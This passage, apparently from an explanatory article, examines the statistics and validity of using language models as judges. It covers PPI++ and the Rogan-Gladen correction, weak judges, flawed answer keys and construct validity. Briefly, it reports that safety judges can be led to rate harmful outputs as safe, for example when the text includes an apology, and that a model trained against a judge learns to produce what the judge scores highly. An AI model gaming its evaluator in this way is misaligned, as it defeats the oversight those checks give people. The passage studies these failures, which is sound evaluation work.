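The number λ controls how much the judge counts. At 0, the estimate is just the human average, and at 1, it is the original version of PPI. PPI++ estimates the value that gives the smallest variance. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the formula in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, is

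λ = n / (n + m) × θ(1 − θ) × J / (p(1 − p))

where m is the number of labelled answers. The example's figures give 0.57. Because J is one of the factors, a useless judge gets a weight of 0. The estimate then has the precision of the human labels, while the Rogan-Gladen estimator divides by J and becomes extremely unstable.

In the example, PPI++ gives an interval of ± 4.9 points. Without a judge, it would take about 330 human labels to get the same precision. However, a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed only to a limited extent when it is no better at the task than the model it grades. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge this way if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The judge in the example has a squared correlation of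 0.48.

Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, even the original PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges predicted these votes poorly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and each calibration set had fewer than 50 votes. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. For half of the six judge and model-pair combinations, the interval around the raw score never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

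PPI++ can still give a wrong estimate if the labelled answers aren't a random sample, for example if a team labels the answers that looked interesting or were easiest to check. The Rogan-Gladen estimator still works if the labelled sample has a different mix of correct and incorrect answers from the full set, but not if the judge's error rates differ between the two. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that if the judge makes more mistakes on high-risk items that many people see, error rates from a validation set chosen for convenience will be wrong for a measurement that gives those items more weight. Arawjo's software randomly picks the items for people to label and reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 labels.

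### One set of labels for two targets

A big practical advantage of the Rogan-Gladen estimator is that researchers can measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for each new model, as long as both are the same for every model. Lee and colleagues show that this works even when the proportion of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the test set.

PPI++ can't reuse labels in this way. Suppose people have labelled only an older target's answers and found 50% correct, and the judge passed 55% of them. The judge passes 69% of the new target's answers, of which 70% are really correct. PPI++ starts from the older target's accuracy, so with λ at 0.57 it would give 50 + 0.57 × (69 − 55) = 58%. Reaching 70% would take an adjustment of 20 points, which requires a λ of 20 / 14, or 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*,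 proves that whenever labels are borrowed from another target, the only λ that removes the bias is 1/J, which makes PPI++ the same as the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

Reusing labels is therefore safe only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a second target is also 70% accurate, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge's specificity is only 0.6. The judge passes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% of the target's answers. Correcting this with the first target's error rates gives (0.75 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 78.6%. The two targets are equally accurate, but the raw scores put the second 6 points ahead, and the correction widens the gap to 8.6 points.

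The correction makes the comparison worse because it divides the raw difference by J. When two targets share the same error rates, the specificity terms cancel and

corrected difference = raw difference / J

Applying the same correction to both targets never changes which one is ahead, as long as J is positive. If the judge has put them in the wrong order, the correction keeps that order and makes the gap look larger.

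#### When errors depend on what is compared

A judge that prefers long answers, or answers from its own model family, will have different error rates for the different models it grades. These differences can matter more than the judge's overall accuracy. In a simulation from *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), three annotators labelled adverse events in a trial where the true treatment effect was 1.0. The least accurate annotator made random errors, which led to an estimate of 0.62. Another was more accurate overall but missed events mainly in the treatment group, which led to an estimate of 0.37. A third missed events mainly in the control group, which led to an estimate of 1.43.

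The same thing can happen when researchers compare prompts instead of models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then either neutrally asked them to reconsider or pressured them. An automatic scorer, which passed ambiguous replies to a judge model, marked whether each reply made an unsupported claim. Its overall F1 score, which reflects both missed positives and false alarms, was high at 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one kind of prompt to 33.3% for another.

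Those rates come from samples of only 38 and 21 replies, and the difference was not statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons. A larger test on 300 matched cases gives better evidence. Based on the scorer's labels, the rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher when the prompt expressed certainty in the model's knowledge than when it was neutral. Based on labels from a separate reference model, which Crayton used in place of human raters, the rise was only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

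Crayton also tried the Rogan-Gladen correction with separate error rates for each prompt. In another comparison, the difference was 11.3 points using the scorer and 7.0 using the reference model. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, but its interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7, so 48 calibration replies per prompt were too few to make the correction useful.

Comparing raw judge scores can be misleading even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, tests on raw judge scores found false differences most often when agreement with people was 0.80 to 0.90 on several common measures, a level researchers often call "almost perfect". The rate of false findings returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because even a small bias can be statistically significant when a judge has little random error.

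### A corrected comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler proposes checking the judge's J for each target, and the difference between the two values (ΔJ), before trusting a corrected comparison. If J is low, any correction that divides by it will be unstable. If ΔJ is clearly different from zero, the correction should not use the same error rates for both targets.

Fiedler simulated two targets with a true difference of 5 points. In one set of simulations, J was always 0.05 higher for one target than for the other. This small mismatch made the shared Rogan-Gladen intervals miss the true difference too often at moderate values of J, and more often as J fell. In another set, the judge had a J of 0.3 for one target and up to 0.6 for the other. At the largest mismatch, the shared correction was further from the true difference than the raw scores were. PPI++ with labels for each target stayed close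 to the intended 95% coverage throughout.

The simulations were favourable to PPI++, so Fiedler also used real answers from two target models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The judge saw each target's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key replaced human labels. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set, and the rest formed the test set.

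The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. The shared correction applies the error rates measured on Qwen's answers to both models.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
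| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared correction | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, Gemma was slightly more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. In the calibration set, the judge had passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its specificity was low for both models, at 0.40 for Qwen and 0.35 for Gemma. The raw scores therefore favoured Qwen by 12.7 points, and dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 increased this gap to 33. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the corrected scores also wrongly put Gemma behind, by 21.8 points.

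The two diagnostics would have revealed the problem in advance. Mistral Large's J was only 0.09 for Gemma, and the interval for ΔJ was far from zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the resulting interval was more than 100 points wide.

PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma above Qwen but overestimated Gemma's lead, possibly because of an unlucky split between calibration and test questions. The widths of the published intervals imply that about 81% of Gemma's calibration answers were correct, compared with about 67% of Qwen's. When the judge is this poor, PPI++ estimates stay close to the calibration averages, so they reproduced that 14-point gap instead of the much smaller one in the test set.

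The mathematics results are less extreme but may be more worrying in practice. The judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ included zero, so the diagnostics gave no clear reason to reject the assumption that the judge's error rates were the same for both models. The two models were almost exactly equal in accuracy, yet both the raw scores and the shared correction put Qwen significantly ahead. When two models are this close, a difference in the judge's error rates can make the comparison wrong even if it is too small for the calibration set to detect.

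Even with unlimited labels, a ΔJ of zero would not be enough to justify using one target's error rates to correct another's scores. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 for one target, and a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 for another. J is 0.6 for both. If the second target is 70% accurate, the judge passes 52% of its answers, and correcting that figure with the first target's error rates gives an estimated accuracy of 37%. This problem can't arise in Fiedler's simulations because they set sensitivity equal to specificity. Researchers should compare the two rates separately, and Fiedler's reporting checklist includes both.

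The difference between two raw scores can also be accurate by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large greatly overestimated both models' accuracy, but by nearly the same amount, so the raw difference was 2.5 points, close to the true difference of 2.6.

Fiedler recommends using PPI++ with separate labels for each target when J is moderate or high, and making weaker claims when J is low. This gives up much of the labelling that shared error rates were meant to save, since checking ΔJ already requires labels for both targets. Once researchers have found stable error rates for a particular judge and group of models, they can reuse those rates in later evaluations of the same models, but a new model would still need its own check.

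### Using only bounds on the error rates

With few human labels, estimates of a judge's error rates can be implausible. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the error rates to certain bounds. Within those bounds, their method looks for the failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that together make the observed human and judge labels most probable.

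In practice, Shen and colleagues get the bounds from the same human labels, so a rough idea of how good the judge is doesn't replace those labels. For example, if a judge catches 18 of 20 known failures, their default setting limits its sensitivity to between about 0.78 and 0.94. More labels tighten the bounds.

The method reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which is roughly the reduction that 10% more human labels would give. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates within each group reduced this error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

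Bounding the judge's error rates introduces some bias. If fixed bounds exclude the true rates, the estimate stays wrong however much data the researcher collects. The bounds also don't solve the problem of comparing targets, because bounds that are right for one target may be wrong for another.

### Whatever the labels measure

All these methods move the judge's average towards the average human label. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human labels as the truth. If people tend to mark confident but wrong answers as correct, the corrected score will include that mistake, and collecting more labels will make the score more precise without removing the mistake.

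The corrected score therefore measures whatever the labels measure. Correcting the same verdicts with preference votes and with an answer key could give two different scores, each with a valid confidence interval. In Crayton's study, where another model supplied the reference labels, even a perfect correction would recover only the score that model would have given.

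## When the judge is no better at the task than the model it grades

Human labels are most expensive for tasks that few people can do, which are often the tasks developers most want to test a new model on. The judge is usually an older model or the new model itself, so it may be no better at the task than the model it grades. Whether it can still grade well depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one.

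### Where checking is easier

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. People who defend model judges often appeal to a similar gap. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "generator-verifier gap", meaning that a model can often evaluate an answer correctly even when it could not have produced a correct answer itself.

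The gap between the skill needed to check an answer and the skill needed to produce one is widest when the check is mechanical. Running a program against a set of tests, or comparing a number with an answer key, takes little of the skill needed to write the program or calculate the number. This is probably why a reference answer helped GPT-4 so much when it graded answers to Zheng and colleagues' maths questions.

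Other flaws take as much skill to see as to avoid. If a physics calculation leaves out a force, every line may be correct, and only a reader who knows that the force belongs there will notice. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tests both skills in medical physics by having models do calculations and look for planted errors. It counts false alarms as well as detections, because a checker that rejects everything catches every error. A dose 100 times too large may look wrong at a glance, but one 5% too large probably won't until someone repeats the calculation, which takes as much work as doing it the first time.

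### Using a weaker model as the answer key

A judge that can't do a task tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how badly this can distort a ranking.

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and its answers serve as the key for grading other models. Target X gets the same 80 right and 5 more. It makes the same mistakes as the judge on the other 15, so it matches the key on 95 questions. Target Y gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so it matches the key on only 85. The judge therefore scores X at 95% and Y at 85%, although X's true accuracy is 85% and Y's is 95%. Dorner and colleagues prove that the whole ranking reverses whenever there are two possible answers and every target is right wherever the judge is right.

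Real models don't fit this pattern exactly. Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key. Llama was right on 79% of the questions. The models' ranking changed a lot but did not fully reverse.

High agreement with the truth doesn't rule out such errors. If a judge grades a share r of a target's answers correctly, its average score for that target can still be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. Without further assumptions, it is guaranteed to rank two targets correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, that is 30 percentage points. Guaranteeing the correct order for targets 2 points apart would require more than 99% agreement on each.

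### Why the judge saves at most half of the labels

PPI++ and similar methods use some human labels to remove the judge's bias. Dorner and colleagues worked out how many human labels a judge can save. In their setting, each of the target's outputs is either right or wrong, and the judge marks it as one or the other. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the judge can mark as many more as the researcher likes. The researcher wants an *unbiased* estimate of the target's true score, meaning one that is correct on average over many repetitions.

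They first prove that no unbiased method in this setting has a smaller variance than PPI++ with the best weight. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the truth, using the judge is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

The paper then shows that if the judge grades at least half of the answers correctly, but no larger a share than the target's true score, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2.

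This second condition means that the judge makes at least as many grading mistakes as the target makes mistakes on the task. If the target gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge misgrades 10, the judge could simply be passing everything, which gives 90% agreement and no information. A judge that makes ten mistakes is most useful if it catches all ten wrong answers and fails ten right ones, but even then only half of the answers it fails are wrong. For this judge, ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8, so a project that needed 1,000 human labels would still need about 556, however many verdicts the judge adds. For more accurate targets, the best possible factor gets closer to 2 but never exceeds it.

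The condition compares the judge's accuracy at grading with the target's accuracy at the task. On yes-or-no questions, the judge's grading accuracy is the same as its accuracy at answering. With more options it can be higher, because a judge that wrongly picks B when the right answer is D will still correctly reject a target that picked C. The limit also loosens as checking gets easier. Under a more general version of the theorem, using a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the target could be equivalent to having up to four times as many labels.

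In practice the savings were often well below the limit. On MMLU, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, it came close to 2 when GPT-4 graded some models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass-or-fail marks helped a little. With probabilities, the factor slightly exceeded 2 when Llama 3.1 405B graded Llama 3 70B, but not when it graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

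#### Grading the newest models

When a company releases a model that beats all earlier ones at some task, every available judge may meet the theorem's condition. A judge could then at best halve the number of expert labels needed. That would be a useful saving if each label takes an expert an hour, but experts would still have to supply at least half the labels.

The theorem covers only unbiased estimates from randomly chosen labels. Methods that accept a little bias, such as Shen and colleagues' bounds on error rates, may get around its limit. So may reusing error rates measured on an older target, though this is risky when the new model makes different mistakes. Dorner and colleagues add that a specially trained evaluator could do better if there is plenty of data to train it.

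On some pairs of systems, Han and Kim's two best judges needed fewer verdicts than human votes to settle on the voters' choice. This doesn't show a much larger saving, because Han and Kim needed the votes to find out that these two judges shared the voters' preferences. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to settle on the voters' choice for eight of 23 pairs, even with the largest samples tested.

### Ranking models without human labels

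Sometimes a researcher only wants to know which target is better. Vossler and colleagues asked when judge scores are enough to determine this, given unlimited verdicts and no human labels.

With two score levels, such as right and wrong, one judge can rank the target models correctly if it has the same error rates for every target and is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one (Youden's J is positive). The judge's pass rate then rises with the target's true accuracy, so the pass rates give the targets' true order but not their true accuracies. If judges treat their own answers differently from everyone else's, the order can still be recovered with at least two judges and four targets.

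With three or more levels, these conditions are no longer enough. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each of two targets, X and Y, as poor (1), fair (2) or good (3). The first two rows of the table show its grades. If the judge makes no mistakes, Y is slightly better. But if its only mistake is marking a fifth of all fair answers as poor, the true grades are those in the last two rows, and X is better.

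| | Poor | Fair | Good | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, judge's grades | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Y, judge's grades | 36 | 24 | 40 | 2.04 |
| X, true grades if the judge is harsh on fair answers | 5 | 75 | 20 | 2.15 |
| Y, true grades if the judge is harsh on fair answers | 30 | 30 | 40 | 2.10 |

Both explanations predict the same judge scores, and in both the judge treats X and Y alike. Grading more answers would therefore not show which explanation is correct. Vossler and colleagues prove that some rankings remain undetermined in this way no matter how many judges are used.

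Merging the levels afterwards doesn't restore the guarantee. If fair and good both count as a pass, the harsh judge wrongly fails 15 of X's 95 passing answers and 6 of Y's 70, so its error rates are no longer the same for both targets.

Knowing how the judge errs can restore the ranking. A researcher who knows that it rarely marks fair answers as poor can rule out the second explanation. A very large difference between two targets' scores may also leave only one plausible order, and a judge that is consistent across many varied targets leaves fewer possible explanations. Vossler and colleagues put beliefs about the judge's errors into a statistical model and vary them to see whether the ranking changes. In some tests, the share of intervals that contained the true value rose by 30%. Human labels can settle the question more directly, because they show how often the judge gives each grade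 to answers of each true grade.

Even the two-level result offers limited reassurance about a weak judge, because the conditions it depends on can fail. In the yes-or-no example above, the judge passed every wrong answer because the targets made only mistakes that the judge also made, which breaks the second condition. Fiedler's biology test broke the first, since the judge passed far more of one model's correct answers than of the other's. Vossler and colleagues note that judges tend to be more consistent when a task is objective and fairly easy to score, which is also where a weak judge causes the least trouble.

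### When the reference answer is wrong

A reference answer lets a weak judge grade a stronger model, because the judge only has to compare the model's answer with the reference. This relies on the person who wrote the reference being right, which is hard to guarantee on research problems.

*TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests AI agents on unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and automatically grades only their final answers. In First Proof, a comparable challenge in mathematics, people assess the proofs. When only the final answer counts, a correct answer is marked wrong if the reference answer is mistaken. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks. They found broken evaluations and found that the best models scored close to the maximum.

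Errors in the answer key matter more as targets improve. Suppose 4 of 50 reference answers are wrong. A target that correctly solves those 4 problems and makes one mistake on the other 46 scores 90% instead of 98%, and four of its five recorded failures are errors in the key. If a weak target made 20 real mistakes, most of its recorded failures would be real, so the same key could have seemed adequate for years.

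Re-examining the failures finds these errors, but it can only raise the score. If the target made the same mistake as the reference, its answer was marked as a pass, and nobody checks it again. To find wrong passes as well as wrong failures, experts would also need to check a random sample of the passes.

Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to any imperfect grader, including humans. So if the majority vote of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model being graded, the crowdworkers' labels are worth little compared with correct ones.

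### Research proposals with no answer key

Some tasks have no reference answer. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that research agents need a reliable way to reject unsound ideas before spending time and computing power on them. Otherwise, automation could multiply flawed research.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can make such judgments about AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model must pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, at 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Every other leading model tested scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

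Even the 60% may be partly luck. If all 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would have scored about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. These gains suggest some real skill, although both tests used the same pairs.

The human figure comes from unusually clear cases. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about. Researchers outside that person's discussion agreed with the preference 77% of the time. Before the discussion and filtering, agreement was 53%, close to chance. Some disagreements came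 from misreading a proposal, but 44% came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

Some of the models' errors look easier to fix. Under the rubric, the models were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but they often did. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

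A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both figures, but the benchmark would still lack an answer key, because its labels record which proposals researchers preferred and it has no results from carrying them out.

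## Does the score measure the property it names?

A model that matched every label in *TASTE* would share experienced researchers' preferences, but calling its score a measure of research judgement is a further claim. *Construct validity* is how well the evidence supports the claim that a score measures the property it is named after.

Validity concerns how people interpret a score. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick describes two ways an interpretation can fail. The measure can leave out part of the property, as when missing warnings don't lower a grade for medical advice. It can also reflect something other than the property, as when a grade for accuracy rises with the length of the answer.

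Chehbouni and colleagues use Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's list of seven kinds of evidence. The table uses invented examples to apply this list to a judge that scores the fluency of summaries.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | Supporting evidence for a fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Garbled summaries score low |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole property? | The rubric includes sentence structure as well as spelling |
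| Convergent | Do the scores match other measures of the property? | They rise and fall with people's fluency ratings |
| Discriminant | Are the scores free of other properties? | A wrong date doesn't lower the score |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related outcomes? | People read high-scoring summaries faster |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what is already known? | Edited summaries outscore first drafts |
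| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Developers who rely on them don't end up with smooth but empty summaries |

The professional standards for educational testing also cover response processes and internal structure, according to Cizek's *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015). A judge's response process is how it reaches a verdict. Internal structure concerns whether the parts of a score relate to one another as the parts of the property being measured do.

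Most people who validate a judge look only for convergent evidence. *LLJ Cards* says that the usual final check is to correlate the judge's scores with a chosen reference, and that this covers one aspect of validity.

### Four assumptions behind the use of judges

Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed widely cited papers on judge models and found four common assumptions: that judges can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cost-effective.

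One objection to using judge models in place of people is that the human ratings used to check the judges may themselves be poor measures. SummEval, a popular set of rated news summaries, shows how loosely researchers can treat a criterion. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, using a definition based on grammar and well-written sentences. Later researchers asked judges for fluency scores from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, sometimes with a different definition or none. One prompt called the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. If a judge's scores correlate with the human ratings despite these differences, it isn't clear what the two have in common.

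Researchers can test whether a judge can suitably replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed such a test, but it requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Suppose each item has labels from three people, whose agreement is 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha. AltRA-Test replaces one randomly chosen label per item with the judge's label and measures agreement again. By default, disagreement may grow by a tenth, here from 0.40 to 0.44, so agreement has to stay above 0.56. The judge passes if the new agreement stays within the allowed margin in at least 95% of random resamples of the data.

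Omar and colleagues ran this test on 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Judges passed in 35.3% of them with a standard step-by-step prompt, and in 47.3% when each judge used the best of five prompting methods for it. About 100 items were often enough for the test. So replacing human raters is sometimes justified, but it can't be assumed. A pass also answers only part of the objection, because the judge preserves what the human raters have in common, including their mistakes.

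Chehbouni and colleagues cite research on judges' capability in which judges replaced the prompt's criteria with their own interpretations and confused fluency with relevance. In another study, small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to rate up to 100% of them as safe.

A defender can answer that human raters also make mistakes, so a judge should be compared with a second person on the same task. Sunkavalli made this comparison on four sets of English essays. The best judge's correlation with one trained examiner ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 across the sets, while a second examiner's ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. On one set, the judge's correlation was higher than the second examiner's. The judge compared less favourably on the size of its errors, coming closer to an examiner's marks than the other examiner did on only one of the four sets. The defender's argument works for ordinary essays,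 but not for outputs that someone has altered to fool the judge or for a model trained to get high scores from it.

The objection about scale centers on developers using judges both to train a model and to test it. The score can then rise because the model has learned to produce what the judge rates highly, and it stops predicting how the model behaves elsewhere. Chehbouni and colleagues describe safety judges that may accept an unsafe text once it includes an apology. This objection applies to using the same or related judges for both jobs, and a developer can keep a separate judge for testing.

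Grading more essays also doesn't require a proportional increase in human marking. On Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays, the judges' typical error was 191 points out of 1,000. Adjusting each judge's average with 10 human-marked essays reduced the error to 167, and using 100 reduced it to 160. The first 10 essays therefore gave most of the improvement, though most of the error remained. After the adjustment with 100 essays, Nova Lite wrongly failed 10% of essays, down from 56%, but wrongly passed 16%, up from 1%, so about a quarter of its pass/fail decisions were still wrong.

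Chehbouni and colleagues object that calling judge models cost-effective ignores lost income for crowdworkers, energy and water use, and possible discrimination, which they treat as threats to consequential validity. Cizek's distinction between the meaning of a score and its use is a good reply. A judge may measure fluency accurately even if putting crowdworkers out of work makes it a bad thing to use.

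Messick includes consequences in validity but accepts much of this point, since he holds that harm counts against an interpretation only when a flaw in the measurement causes it. Discrimination can be such a flaw. Cizek describes an experiment in which men packed golf balls more slowly than women because they stood too close to the assembly line for their longer arms. The men's poor results showed that the test was partly measuring arm length. If a judge model gave lower marks to one group's equally good writing, that would likewise be evidence that its scores partly measure something other than quality.

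The replies on replacement, capability and scale all depend on checking a judge for each use, which is close to what Chehbouni and colleagues recommend. Their review was selective, so it can't show how often judge scores fail. They also see promise in judges, partly because judges could spare people from labelling traumatic material.

### Verdicts that ought to change

Most tests of judges change something irrelevant, such as answer order, and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that passed every answer would get a perfect result on these tests. Messick thought experiments were especially informative about what a score means, and a suitable one here is to change the property itself and see whether the verdict changes too.

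*A Judge Should Know What Changed* combines both tests. Its researchers measured two rates:

S = share of edits that leave the property alone after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of edits that alter the property after which the verdict changes

The property was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Take the claim "The method may improve performance in this basin." The verdict should stay the same if "in this basin" moves to the front of the sentence, but it should change if "this basin" becomes "all basins", because the claim then covers places nobody studied. Whether an edit should change the verdict depends on the criterion, not on the size of the edit. Rewriting the sentence in formal language doesn't affect whether it overclaims, but it would change a grade for tone.

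S and R can take any combination of values, because a judge could keep its verdict after any share of the harmless edits and change it after any share of the others. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, and one that reverses its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. The researchers report the rates separately because averaging them would give both useless judges 0.5.

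#### How the researchers built the test

One model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three people, who didn't know which sentence was the original, then decided whether each edit had changed how far the claim went. The researchers had tried leaving this decision to the checking model, but it rejected an entire group of 12 sound edits that made claims more confident. A test built that way would have contained only changes a model could already notice.

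The three annotators labelled 478 pairs of sentences and agreed 85% of the time. Filtering left 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that didn't. It removed two kinds of edit that were supposed to preserve the claim, both of which made sentences longer, because the annotators disagreed about them. Some of the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. One annotator also thought that a more precise description changes what a sentence claims, and the instructions hadn't settled that question. The final S therefore rests on only three kinds of edit, and harder ones might lower it.

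Seven judges from different developers graded the claims. The researchers used a cut-off to turn each judge's grades into verdicts, and set it so that the judge's verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of the harmless edits. This makes the judges more comparable, since a more sensitive cut-off would cause a judge's verdict to change after more of the real changes but also after more of the harmless ones.

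#### Wider claims and more confident claims

The judges were usually steady when they should have been (average S of 0.945), but they missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered (average R of 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093.

The researchers divided the edits that altered a claim into two groups. *Scope* edits made the claim cover more situations, and *strength* edits made it more confident about the same situations. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, with an invented example of each edit.

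| Edit | Example | Group | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | "some rivers" to "all rivers" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Neighbouring field added | "floods" to "floods and droughts" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Single observation made general | "improved" to "improves" | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | "this basin" to "river basins" | Scope | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | "in dry years" deleted | Strength | 37.9% |
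| Intensifier added | "improves" to "substantially improves" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | "may improve" to "improves" | Strength | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | "in this basin" moved | Harmless | 8.4% |
| More formal wording | "shows" to "demonstrates" | Harmless | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | a word put in bold | Harmless | 2.9% |

Judges detected 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits, a gap of 12.1 percentage points (95% interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges detected a larger share of scope edits, although the gap for Llama 4 Scout was only 0.3 points. Edit size doesn't explain the gap, because the typical change in length was about 5% in both groups.

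How the edits are grouped is debatable. Deleting "in dry years" arguably makes a claim cover more situations, which would make it a scope edit. If it swaps groups with the change from "improved" to "improves", the grouping explains about 50% of the variation between kinds of edit, compared with 40% under the original grouping. The researchers mention an alternative grouping that fits this well but keep the one they registered in advance. Under either grouping, judges were worst at noticing a missing "may" or an added "substantially".

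The abstract reports that scope and strength respond in opposite directions when a model is told to be accurate, but the researchers did not run that experiment. Such a result would explain why telling a model to be accurate can increase overgeneralisation. The researchers also planned to test whether combining several judges raises S without raising R, but haven't done so.

### Labels that surface features can predict

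If judges miss so many changes, their high agreement with standard benchmarks needs an explanation. The researchers suspected that the benchmarks' labels were the cause. They trained simple programs to predict which of two answers was labelled as better, using only the answers' length, counts of features such as punctuation and digits, or short strings of characters. The programs had no access to the question or any evidence.

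The researchers examined five public label sets, but one of them, HelpSteer2, contains separate ratings and no pairs. The range of 55% to 67% in the abstract therefore comes from four sets:

| Label set | Labels predicted from surface features |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

In RewardBench, choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs, while guessing would get 50%. An attempt to remove the advantage of long answers seems to have created one for short answers. Choosing by length probably comes closest to 50% on RM-Bench, because its designers deliberately included both good and bad answers in several styles.

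The surface programs predicted 99.6% of labels in another set, where each label followed from how the text was produced, so a judge could score almost perfectly there without understanding the text. The researchers therefore propose measuring how much room a label set leaves for real judgement by subtracting the best surface program's agreement rate from the rate people reach. On MT-Bench, experts agreed with one another 81% of the time, which leaves roughly 14 percentage points, compared with the 31 points between 81% and guessing.

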